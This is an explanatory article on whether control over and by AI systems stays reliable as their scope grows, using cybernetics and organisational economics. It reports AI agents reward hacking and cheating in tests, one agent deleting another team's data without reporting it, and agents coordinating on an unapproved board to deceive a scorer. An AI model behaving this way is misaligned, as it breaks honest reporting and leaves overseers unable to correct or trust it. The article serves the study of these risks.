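# Whether an AI's control stays reliable as it governs larger systems

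## What does it mean for an AI's control to be reliable as its scope grows?

When people delegate work to an AI system, they must be able to direct and correct it, and the AI must be able to direct whatever it runs for them, such as software, a budget, a fleet of vehicles or a team of other AIs. Both kinds of control are fairly easy to arrange for a small task. AI safety researchers study whether both stay reliable as the AI takes on more. The question has older roots in the study of large organisations and in cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines, animals and societies.

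A delivery company might ask an AI to correct the addresses in a spreadsheet. The AI edits the file, an employee compares it with the old version, and the job is done in minutes. Some years later, the company could have the AI run its logistics. The AI now plans routes, rents warehouse space, and negotiates with carriers. It delegates most of the work to 300 AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

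The AI's *scope*, meaning how much it governs, has grown in five ways. Its task used to take minutes and now has no natural end. It used to work alone and now directs 300 agents. It faced one kind of problem in the spreadsheet, but in the logistics job it has to handle strikes, storms, new customs rules and customers who change their minds. Its authority has gone from write access to one file to spending money and signing contracts. Its mistakes have also become harder to undo. The employee could restore the old spreadsheet, but a truckload of vaccines can't be saved after a night in the heat.

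These dimensions of scope can vary independently. An AI that opens the gates of a dam has a short, simple task, but a mistake could be irreversible. A chatbot handles an enormous variety of situations with almost no authority. So evidence about longer tasks, for example, doesn't automatically apply to larger teams.

The *upper link* is people's control over the AI, and the *lower link* is the AI's control over the system it runs. Either can fail while the other works. If the AI steers its 300 agents precisely towards something the company never wanted, only the upper link has failed. If the AI has the same goals as the company but its agents ignore instructions or block each other's trucks, the failure is in the lower link. Parcels go astray in both cases, but the two failures need different repairs.

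Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. The logistics AI is both an agent of the company and a principal to the 300 systems below it. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI aims at what its principals intend. *Oversight* means checking what an AI does and correcting its mistakes. Oversight can partly make up for poor alignment, as long as the checkers keep up with the work. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an AI is trained or tested and those in which it is used. An AI tested on tidy spreadsheets undergoes a mild shift when it is given a messy one. Growth in scope brings distribution shift almost by definition, because the larger job includes situations that the smaller one didn't.

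### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the writing on losing control to AI never defines control. It defines someone as being in control if they can set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably reach them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery. The paper sets no threshold for "reliably" and leaves that to whoever sets the goal. The choice matters a good deal for an AI with wide scope, since a company may accept 5% of its parcels arriving late but not 5% of its contracts being illegal.

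The definition applies to both links because Chin and colleagues count an AI as a goal-setter if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. The definition also makes control relative to a level. A shepherd can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company can deliver parcels without deciding how each driver takes a corner. People could likewise keep control at the upper link without inspecting every action of 300 agents.

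Some theorists doubt that anyone controls large social systems. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that an outsider can disturb such a system but never command it, and they recommend observing how it works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is already close to what they mean by control. That seems right, but it implies that control over a large system is mostly indirect, working through incentives and constraints, which makes it harder to verify.

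Chin and colleagues name four requirements for being in control, all of which become harder to meet as scope grows: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough different responses to match the disturbances that arise (*requisite variety*); and subgoals aligned with the main goal.

Resetting a goal is easy with the spreadsheet, because the employee just types a new instruction. In the logistics job, the goal has already become contracts, routes and orders to 300 agents. Chin and colleagues give the example of a road closure that makes delivery by truck impossible, so the company has to switch transport, delay or cancel. For the lower link to hold, the AI must withdraw the old subgoal from every agent still working towards it. For the upper link to hold, people must be able to withdraw the AI's goal in the same way, and they have fewer options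 the longer it has run and the less it can undo. Failing to reset a minor goal can also ruin a major one. In another example from Chin and colleagues, a tourist who refuses to leave the planned route to the airport misses the flight and loses the holiday.

The loop of sensing, deciding and acting needs information that is detailed and recent enough. The employee can see everything the AI did to one file, but when it runs 300 agents she sees a dashboard, and the AI itself may see little of its agents beyond their own reports. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes a given door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to force it. An overseer who samples the AI's work once a day leaves a far longer gap. Deciding well also requires a good model of the system being controlled. Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved a version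 of this in 1970, known as the "good regulator theorem". Distribution shift can make a once-good model wrong. A person overseeing a process too complex for them may also freeze, a failure that the designers of the oversight could have predicted.

Chin and colleagues use "alignment" of subgoals in a wider sense that includes effects as well as aims. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. Subordinates can therefore be misaligned even when nobody means harm. For example, one manager cuts costs by dismissing staff while another raises output by hiring, and the company pays for the turnover. Misalignment can also arise when a company measures delivery by barcode scans at the customer's address, and a driver scans a parcel and keeps it. Adding agents creates more opportunities for misalignment. 300 agents form 44,850 pairs, and any pair that shares a truck, a budget or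 a database can interfere with each other's work. Instructions also lose content as they pass down through levels, a well-known problem in large hierarchies.

### Ashby's law

The law of requisite variety can be stated precisely, and it sets a limit on regulation that no amount of cleverness removes. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. In the tables Ashby considered, different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same, so a regulator that always responds the same way can't reduce the number of outcomes.

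Suppose the logistics AI meets 100 kinds of disturbance and has 20 responses. Since 20 responses have to cover 100 disturbances, at least one response must serve for five or more of them. Those five disturbances, met with the same response, end in five different outcomes. Hence

$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}} = \frac{100}{20} = 5.$$

If only one outcome is acceptable, such as the parcel arriving intact and on time, the AI needs at least 100 responses. Ashby also measured variety in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the count, which turns the division into a subtraction. With 100 disturbances and 20 responses, 6.64 bits of disturbance minus 4.32 bits of response leave 2.32 bits of uncontrolled outcome, or five outcomes. The law gives only the minimum, and 20 badly chosen responses can leave many more than five outcomes.

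A wider scope increases the numerator of that fraction. If each of 300 agents can be either on schedule or stuck, the fleet has $2^{300}$ possible states, too many for a central controller to list a response to each. The obvious solution is to delegate, so that each agent handles its own disturbances. Ashby noted in 1958 that a team of $n$ people might have up to $n$ times the capacity of one person, provided that the team is well organised. The difficulty then becomes organising the agents well.

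Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do in operation. Only what it will do counts towards Ashby's law. A heater may have the power to keep a room warm in a blizzard and still fail because its owner capped the output to save fuel. Permissions work like that cap. If the company forbids its AI to cancel contracts or reroute medicines without approval, it gains some assurance on the upper link but leaves the AI fewer responses on the lower link. Chin and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off between variety and alignment, though they allow that a subordinate sometimes needs more freedom to serve its superior well.

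How strictly the law applies in practice is open to dispute. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on cybernetics, objects that variety can also fall spontaneously, with no matching response. A bacterium copes with many kinds of danger using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Buffers such as spare warehouse stock have a similar effect, absorbing a late delivery before anyone has to react to it. In such cases the environment lets differences die out, so the condition on Ashby's table doesn't hold. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but it means the company can reduce the number of disturbances its AI has to answer by paying to hold more slack.

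### How small failure rates add up

A larger scope also brings more occasions to fail. Call one attempt at one task a run. If an AI fails in each run with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Measured rates of cheating give some realistic values for $p$. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of 20 models for *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's check by cheating instead of doing the work as intended. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in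 a shared store of software components. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, the chance that a model cheats at least once in 100 independent runs is $1-0.992^{100}$, or about 55%. The table shows the same calculation for other models. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from Faisal, and the others come from Gray Swan.

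| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The tests concern the upper link because they measure how an agent treats the task its user gave it. But the same arithmetic would apply to the lower link if a logistics AI handed 100 tasks to agents of the same kind.

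The formula can also be used to find how low the rate of cheating per run must be for a given scope. To keep the chance of any cheating below 5% over 100 runs, the rate must be about 0.05% per run, some sixteen times lower than Astra's. Over 10,000 runs, it must be about five in a million. Oversight can make up part of the difference. If a check catches and reverses nine cases in ten, Astra's rate of uncorrected cheating drops to 0.08%, and the chance of at least one uncorrected case reaches 55% after 1,000 runs instead of 100. Checking that always catches the same share of cases therefore allows scope to grow only by a fixed multiple at the same risk, and beyond that the checking has to improve. These figures assume that the rate per run stays the same, but it may change as tasks get longer and harder.

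The cheating rates come from test scenarios, not from the field, and they are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which means the chance of at least one case in ten runs could be anywhere from 11% to 56%. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. Field data that could settle the matter are scarce. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them graded as irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

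Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one. An average over 25 scenarios can hide very uneven behaviour. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of exactly 0.8%. A company whose work resembles the 24 harmless scenarios would see no cheating in 100 runs, while a company whose work resembles the remaining one would have an 89% chance of seeing it within ten. Copies of one model also share weaknesses. In the extreme case where 100 copies either all cheat or all behave, the chance of any cheating is only 0.8%, but any cheating would involve all 100 copies.

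Failures are also not independent when agents see each other's work, and this case is worse because the failure rate itself can rise. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Keeping agents apart is not always easy. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

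Failures that happen together affect the company differently from the same number spread over a year. The company can send a replacement when one truck breaks down. But if an earthquake stops most of the fleet at once, Chin and colleagues observe, it may have lost control of timely delivery altogether.

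## Why do people lose control of large organisations?

A company can lose control of its trucks even without an earthquake. If the delivery company had run its logistics with human managers and 300 drivers, all honest and good at their jobs, the owner would still have got less than she asked for, and the shortfall would have grown with the company. Economists explain this by pointing out that a person can attend to only a few things at once and that messages change when people pass them on.

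Evidence about human organisations is mainly relevant to the lower link, because the head of a company directs employees much as the AI directs its agents. It is also relevant to the upper link when people govern through an AI, because any control they lose in instructing the AI compounds with the control the AI loses over its agents.

### How layers lose information

The owner can't direct 300 drivers herself, because she has limited time to listen, decide and explain. A supervisor's *span of control* is the number of subordinates they handle directly. If it is seven, the owner needs seven regional managers, each with up to seven supervisors, each with up to seven drivers. That makes four levels, with room for 343 drivers. In general, a firm with $N$ workers at the bottom and a span of $s$ needs about $\log_s N + 1$ levels. A wider span means fewer levels but leaves each manager less time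 for each subordinate.

An instruction from the owner now passes through three conversations before it reaches a driver. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) divides each conversation into four steps: one person formulates the message and transmits it, and another receives it and remembers it. At every step, part of the message can be lost or changed, or something new can be added. The owner might say that medicines go first unless a customer has paid for same-day delivery. The regional manager passes this on as "medicines first", and the supervisor, who knows where most medicines go, tells the drivers to start with the pharmacies. A driver carrying insulin to a private address then leaves it until the evening, although nobody has disobeyed an instruction.

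The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such chains in experiments published in 1920 and 1932, using a procedure known as serial reproduction, in which each person retold a passage to the next. In the account that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint, names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites. Participants were often quite satisfied, believing they had left out only minor details. In a version with drawings, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, starting with an owl, and the last sketch was recognisably a cat. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also cite a 2014 review by Roediger and colleagues, who found that virtually every later experiment of this type agreed with Bartlett that errors become more likely as the chain gets longer.

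People in an office can write orders down and ask questions, which players in a retelling game can't. A memo can pass through ten levels unchanged. But managers can't just forward most instructions, because each level has to turn a general aim into more specific orders. The supervisor's "pharmacies" was his interpretation of the owner's words, and a written copy of them would have prevented it only if he had read it with the insulin in mind.

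Reports going up have the same problem, and they also become less detailed. If the owner was already busy when she ran 50 drivers, she can't take in as much detail about each of 300. The economist Kenneth Boulding told a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1966 that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

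Control over one thing, such as spending, is poor evidence of control over another. The 2015 paper describes a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone that one of the paper's authors came across in the 1980s. The local government never supplied the transport it had promised, so after a few months of desk work the foreign experts had nothing left to do. They were still there two or three years later. Spending had probably followed the budget exactly, but someone in the hierarchy had not told a superior that there was no output. The paper's second case is BP in the 2000s. Its managers knew where the money went, but they did not know how unsafe their operations were until the disasters at its Texas refinery and the Deepwater Horizon rig.

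Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials act at least partly from self-interest, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that everyone in the chain means well. Self-interested officials send up reports that are too favourable and too close to what their superiors already believe, and they interpret orders in ways that suit themselves or their departments. These distortions tend to accumulate from level to level. Downs concluded that in a tall hierarchy, much of what people at the bottom do may have nothing to do with the goals of those at the top. In 1966 he stated this as a "law of diminishing control", which says that leaders' control weakens as their organisation grows.

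Downs recommended duplicate channels of information and ways to bypass the middle levels. These look wasteful, but leaders need them to tell how much the official channels distort information. He also saw a drawback to such checks, which he stated as another law: any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. His examples were the US Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office. An overseer who hires inspectors soon has a hierarchy of inspectors, whose reports can also go wrong.

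### Williamson's model

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned this mechanism into a formula. He defined the *control fraction* $a$ as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. He assumed that $a$ is the same at every level and that what is lost at one level is not recovered at the next. A firm with $n$ levels has $n-1$ steps from top to bottom, so the workers fulfil a share $a^{n-1}$ of the top manager's intentions. The rest, $1-a^{n-1}$, is the *control loss*. With $a=0.9$, the owner of the four-level delivery company gets 73% of what she wants from her drivers.

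The model weighs this loss against the benefits of size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn set it out as follows. One person sits at the top and each manager has $s$ subordinates, so there are $s^{n-1}$ workers at the bottom. A perfectly directed worker would produce one unit of output. Because of control loss, each produces only $a^{n-1}$ units, and the firm as a whole produces $(as)^{n-1}$. Each unit sells at a price $P$ and costs $r$ in materials and other expenses apart from wages. Workers earn $w_0$, and pay rises by a factor $b$ with each level above them. Adding up the wages of all levels gives $w_0(s^n-b^n)/(s-b)$, in which $b^n$ is small enough to ignore. Net revenue is then

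$$(P-r)(as)^{n-1} \;-\; w_0\,\frac{s^n}{s-b}.$$

To find the best number of levels, set the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero:

$$(P-r)(as)^{n-1}\ln(as) \;=\; w_0\,\frac{s^n}{s-b}\,\ln s.$$

Dividing both sides by $(P-r)\,s^{n-1}\ln(as)$ leaves the cumulative control on its own:

$$a^{n-1} \;=\; \frac{w_0}{P-r}\cdot\frac{s}{s-b}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(as)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the best number of levels,

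$$n^* \;=\; 1+\frac{1}{\ln a}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{w_0}{P-r}\cdot\frac{s}{s-b}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(as)}\right).$$

This is a maximum as long as $a$ is below 1 and $as$ is above 1.

Suppose each manager in a firm has five subordinates ($s=5$), pay rises by half with each level ($b=1.5$), and a worker's wage is 30% of the margin on a unit of output ($w_0/(P-r)=0.3$). With $a=0.90$, the formula gives 8.4, or about eight levels. The table shows results for firms with close to eight levels, with net revenue in multiples of the margin $P-r$.

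| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Share of the top's intentions fulfilled | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | 506 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 1,607 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 48% | 3,885 |
| 9 | 390,625 | 43% | 741 |
| 10 | 1,953,125 | 39% | −80,373 |

Each worker costs the firm 0.43 of the margin on one unit, including a share of the managers' pay. At eight levels, each worker produces 0.48 units, so the firm makes a small profit on each of a very large number of workers. At ten levels, each produces 0.39 units, and the firm loses money on each of nearly two million workers.

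Raising $a$ to 0.95 moves the best number of levels to about 17, and 0.99 moves it to about 85. A firm of 85 levels would have about $5\times10^{58}$ workers. It would run out of people before reaching that size, and out of customers, which the model ignores by assuming that the price stays the same however much the firm sells. It would also be too slow, because if a message took a day to pass between levels, an order would take 84 days to reach the workers and their answer another 84 to come back. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* treats such delay as a cost alongside wages. Even the 17-level firm would need about 150 billion workers, so in this example control loss can be what stops a firm from growing only if $a$ is somewhat below 0.95.

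The formula also implies that a firm that improves its communication and then grows to its new best size has no more control over its workers than before. At the best size, the workers fulfil 48% of the top's intentions when $a$ is 0.90, 44% when it is 0.95 and 43% when it is 0.99. The share changes little because the right-hand side of the equation for $a^{n-1}$ depends mostly on wages and prices, and hardly on $a$. The same would hold if AI raised $a$, as long as whoever sets the organisation's size cares only about net revenue.

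### The dispute over whether size has a limit

Much depends on the assumption that $a$ is a fixed number. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) made it depend on how hard employees choose to work, which depends in turn on how their superiors supervise them. They concluded that the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but that loss of control may limit it if they can. For example, a driver who knows that the supervisor rides along only on Tuesdays has less reason to work on other days than a driver who might be observed at any moment. AI models that can tell when they are being tested raise a similar problem at the upper link.

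Camacho and White replied in the same journal with *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981). Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard the note as a mathematical refutation and think the no-limit result survives only with "brave additional assumptions". Other economists didn't treat the matter as closed. Goubko and Mishin's review of the field, *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, describes a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which managers both monitor and produce, and profit keeps rising with size. The review presents it alongside the work of Martin Beckmann, who showed in 1960 that administrative costs grow roughly in proportion to the firm and so can't stop it from growing.

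Part of the disagreement comes from using $a$ for two things. Calvo, Wellisz and Qian use a low $a$ to mean that people shirk, while Williamson also uses it for people who work hard on the wrong thing. Surprise inspections can make the driver with the insulin drive faster, but he'll still start with the pharmacies. So even if the 1978 result is sound, it shows at most that good supervision removes the limit caused by laziness, and the losses that Bartlett measured would remain.

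The result also depends on whether $a$ stays constant from level to level. Suppose the loss is 10% at the lowest step, 5% at the next, and keeps halving. The product of the control fractions then stays above 81%, however many levels the firm adds. Control disappears in a tall hierarchy only if the losses at the upper levels don't shrink fast enough.

Goubko and Mishin modelled when loss of control limits an organisation's size. In their model, managers decide how much effort to spend on controlling each subordinate, and perfect control would be infinitely expensive. A manager's costs, and therefore wage, grow as a power of the size of the unit below. If the exponent is above 1, managers of larger units exert less control and profit peaks at a finite size. If it is below 1, they exert more control and there may be no limit. Goubko and Mishin consider both cases possible, but they cite wage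 data that put the exponent between 0.2 and 0.4, well within the range where the model requires no limit. One reason to be careful with that result is that the model assumes managers pass information about their subordinates upwards without distortion, which leaves out half of the mechanism by which organisations lose control.

### Does control eventually fail for good?

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make a stronger claim than Williamson. They conjecture that every organisation, whatever its size, will eventually become uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders no longer know enough to find out what is wrong. They also claim that this is irreversible and happens even in a perfectly stable environment with honest employees.

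Their argument rests on a simulation of one boss and one worker. The boss needs information to give good orders, and gets it by asking the worker. The less she knows, the worse her questions are, and bad questions bring bad answers. Let $x$ be the quality of her information, from 0 to 1, and let $k$ be the share of a message that survives garbling, which varies at random. The worker's answer has the quality

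$$\min(k\,x^{d}+e,\;1),$$

where $e$ is extra information that reaches the boss whatever she asks. The answer is garbled once more on its way to her and becomes her new $x$. Then the cycle repeats.

In an early version the exponent $d$ was 1, and control varied but never collapsed. The authors thought this unrealistic and raised $d$ to 1.2. Control then collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs within 100 decision periods, at unpredictable times, and in the other two when the authors extended them. They justify the change with Bartlett's finding, and some later ones, that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. That is a fair reason for an exponent above 1, but it doesn't show that the exponent is 1.2, or that the effect is present when the boss knows nearly everything. The collapse depends entirely on this exponent. With $d=1$, a boss who is missing 1% of the picture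 gets an answer that is missing about 1%. With $d=1.2$, the answer is missing 1.2%, and the gap grows to about 6% after ten cycles, even without any new garbling.

The extra information $e$ matters just as much. In the published program it is only 0.003, while no single message loses more than 2% of its content. If $e$ were 0.044, the boss's information would never fall below 98% in the equations, because every answer would make up for the worst possible garbling before it. If $e$ were 0.09, she would recover even from complete ignorance. The paper's claim that further sources of information can postpone the collapse but never prevent it therefore doesn't follow from its equations. Real messages can lose far more than 2%, so a bad enough one might still cause a collapse, but with enough independent information the collapse wouldn't be permanent.

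The simulation therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a leader who learns almost everything from the people she directs is in danger of losing touch without noticing. Most owners have other sources, such as customer complaints and the bank balance. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn mention that Unilever's Dutch branch cultivated its works councils, which represent employees, partly because they told management things that the hierarchy didn't. For an AI system, the corresponding question at the upper link is how much people can learn about its work without asking it.

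### Evidence from 784 companies

*Diseconomies of Scale* argues that if nothing limited the size of firms, industries would concentrate until a single global company remained. This hasn't happened, but many things other than control loss could explain it. Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tried to separate the causes. He collected data on 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the reference year, and tested four sources of bureaucratic failure that Williamson listed in 1975. All four are hard to observe, so he used a proxy for each. He then estimated how each one relates to growth and profitability, allowing for economies of scale and for how the firm organised itself.

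| Source of failure | Stand-in | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees feel little commitment | Labour cost per employee | −0.14 | −0.09 | p < 10% |
| Managers lose touch and entrench themselves | Age of the company, years its leaders have served | −0.61 | −0.46 | p < 0.1% |
| Large firms can't reward individual merit well | Research spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37 | p < 0.1% |
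| Communication becomes distorted | Number of hierarchical levels | +0.09 | −0.16 | p = 21.2% |

The effects are in standard deviations, so an increase of one standard deviation in managerial insularity, for example, goes with growth 0.61 standard deviations lower. Canbäck also found that bureaucratic failure increases with size, and that economies of scale and having separate divisions partly compensate for it. When he plotted average cost against output, the trend line was roughly U-shaped, as in economics textbooks, falling at first and then rising for the largest firms. The growth rate fell with size.

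The last row of the table tests Williamson's 1967 mechanism, and the result is inconclusive. This may be because the number of levels is an imperfect stand-in. It measures how many times people pass a message on, but not how much gets lost each time. Williamson's formula also predicts that firms with good communication will choose to have more levels. If so, tall firms would be tall partly because they suffer less from distortion, and a comparison between firms would hide the damage that each additional level does.

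The data also has weaknesses. Canbäck knew the number of levels for only 386 of the 784 firms, and labour costs for only 146. The statistical model fits loosely, with a chi-square of 398 on 43 degrees of freedom, a ratio of about 9 where researchers usually want less than 5. The cost and growth curves include no control variables. Data from one year also can't show what would happen to a given firm if it grew.

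The data show that size harms large manufacturers, mostly by slowing their growth, but they don't establish a maximum size. Canbäck noted that at the time of his research no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. This fits the worked example above with $a=0.90$ fairly well, but that example's numbers are only illustrative, and the absence of larger firms so far doesn't prove that they are impossible. The clearest effects in the table concern out-of-touch managers and poorly targeted rewards, which suggests that incentive problems do at least as much harm as garbled messages.

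### When managers stop looking at the work

The essay *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* describes how such incentives might develop. In a company with only a chief executive and one person making widgets, the executive sees whether the company earns money, and the worker sees whether the widgets come out right. A middle manager sees less of either. Once there are three layers of middle managers, some people in the centre never speak to anyone who works on a concrete problem. Their superiors can't easily judge them and rely on visible signs of success instead, so the managers learn to produce those signs.

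This problem with measuring performance is familiar, but the essay adds that it reinforces itself, because people who care most about promotion tend to get promoted and then promote others like themselves. By the company's second generation, managers mainly do what looks valuable. From the third on, they pretend to, and eventually many assume that everyone else is pretending too. In Williamson's model, $a$ would fall over time as well as with each new level.

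The evidence is a handful of anecdotes. In one, a manager at a company of about 500 people distorted his team's performance figures. An employee noticed but waited months before telling the manager's superior, who was too busy to act. In another, the essay's author built a tool at Spotify for giving new employees their software permissions, while a team in a different office built one that did part of the same job. When the two teams found out, the author was struck by how easily reasons came to mind for keeping the first tool instead of the second. Both teams carried on for about another year, and neither ever quite finished its tool. The author calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and says it would be fair to ask for real empirical work on how common the problem is.

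A reader who had spent more than ten years as a middle manager, in organisations of over 1,000 people, had seen similar things happen but defended the job on two grounds. Senior managers who try to do without a middle layer often get drawn into details they last understood years ago. Somebody also has to settle disputes between teams. For example, the people who make widget 5 might want it blue because blue is easier to produce, while marketing wants it red because red sells and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks. Each team is right about its own part of the problem, and none has time to study the others'. Middle managers can compare the three options and choose one, though the two teams they overrule will probably think management is incompetent.

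Complaints from lower-level staff are weak evidence of lost control, because sensible coordination produces them too. Haeffele and Hobson point out in *Inside Leviathan* that the hierarchies people complain about allow large companies and public agencies to grow, pay everyone and keep proper accounts. Tighter control also has side effects. In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, the economist Williamson (1988) drew on sociologists who had found that new demands for control do increase control, but that workers also adapt to them in unintended ways. A company that responds to distorted reports by adding more targets may get more distorted reports. If it removes the middle layers instead, disputes about a single product go to a chief executive who has many other products to oversee.

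## Would a company run by aligned AIs escape those limits?

An AI chief executive could oversee many products by running a copy of itself for each one. If the copies shared its goals, they would have no reason to distort their reports or protect their own departments. Some writers conclude that a company staffed by such AIs could grow far larger than any company today. This argument addresses the chief executive's control over its copies, but it assumes that the AIs already want what the person at the top wants.

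### The case for much larger companies

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, imagined companies in which every worker is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. Dai thinks they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, and that most of this cost comes from people wanting different things. For example, regional managers who want bigger fleets will exaggerate how many trucks they need. The owner can't trust their answers, so she pays auditors and haggles. If the managers were AGIs aligned to her, they would tell her the true number when she asked.

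Mergers would become more attractive too. A trucking monopoly and a warehouse monopoly charge each other more than their services cost to provide, so they miss some trades that would benefit both. If they merged, they could charge each other only the cost. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and thought some governments might nationalise their industries to achieve this.

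Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AGIs of this kind but replied that workers with the right goals still need to know what to do. In Shah's experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for an employee to understand easily, not that people's aims conflicted. Explaining the whole plan to everyone could take a lot of work. Shah also doubted that the argument holds for a company built from specialised AI services, because each is optimised for its own task and their aims could conflict. Dai agreed about specialised services, which matters for a logistics AI whose 300 agents come from different suppliers.

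Dai answered the first point by arguing that a merged company can leave its divisions to work as they did before, while the chief executive looks only for the rare cases in which coordinating them helps. Dai took this arrangement from the economist Robin Hanson. The merged company needs hardly more communication than the separate companies did, so communication doesn't stop it from growing. Neither Dai nor Shah had data, but Shah came to think that conflicts of motive are a bigger problem than communication. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

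In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) added advantages that come from AIs being software. A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as it could pay for the computing power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise some 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central AI could then absorb what the copies learn, through summaries or by editing its own neural network. The copies could also exchange the network's internal representations instead of words, which led Patel to expect "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

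### Motives and information

Dai and Shah were discussing two different kinds of control loss. *Motive loss* arises because subordinates want something different from what their superior wants. *Information loss* arises because messages lose content on the way and nobody has time to attend to everything. Aligned workers remove only motive loss. Williamson, quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, wrote that control loss exists even when the objectives of subordinates and superiors are "perfectly consonant".

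How much larger a company could grow with aligned AIs depends on how much of its loss of control comes from differing motives and how much from lost information. Let $m$ be the share of a superior's intentions that survives differing motives at one step down the hierarchy, and $i$ the share that survives lost information. Williamson's control fraction is then $a = m \times i$. Perfect alignment sets $m$ to 1, so $a$ equals $i$. The table applies this to the example firm from the previous section, which had a control fraction of 0.90 and did best with about eight levels.

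| Share surviving differing motives ($m$) | Share surviving lost information ($i$) | Best number of levels once AIs are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.91 | 0.99 | 85 |

All three firms start with nearly the same control loss. Alignment adds only one level to the first firm, though that still means five times as many workers. In the third, control loss practically stops limiting the firm. Nobody has measured how much of a real company's control loss comes from motives and how much from garbled messages. Canbäck's figures for US manufacturers suggest that motives matter at least as much, but Bartlett's volunteers garbled stories they had no motive to change.

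Copying mainly reduces motive loss, and only if the original is aligned. Copies of an AI with the wrong goal will pursue the wrong goal together. Copying also reduces misinterpretation, which is one kind of information loss. The supervisor who turned "medicines first" into "start with the pharmacies" knew different things from the owner and relied on his own assumptions to interpret the order. A copy starts with the same knowledge as the AI that gives the order, so it is more likely to read the order as intended.

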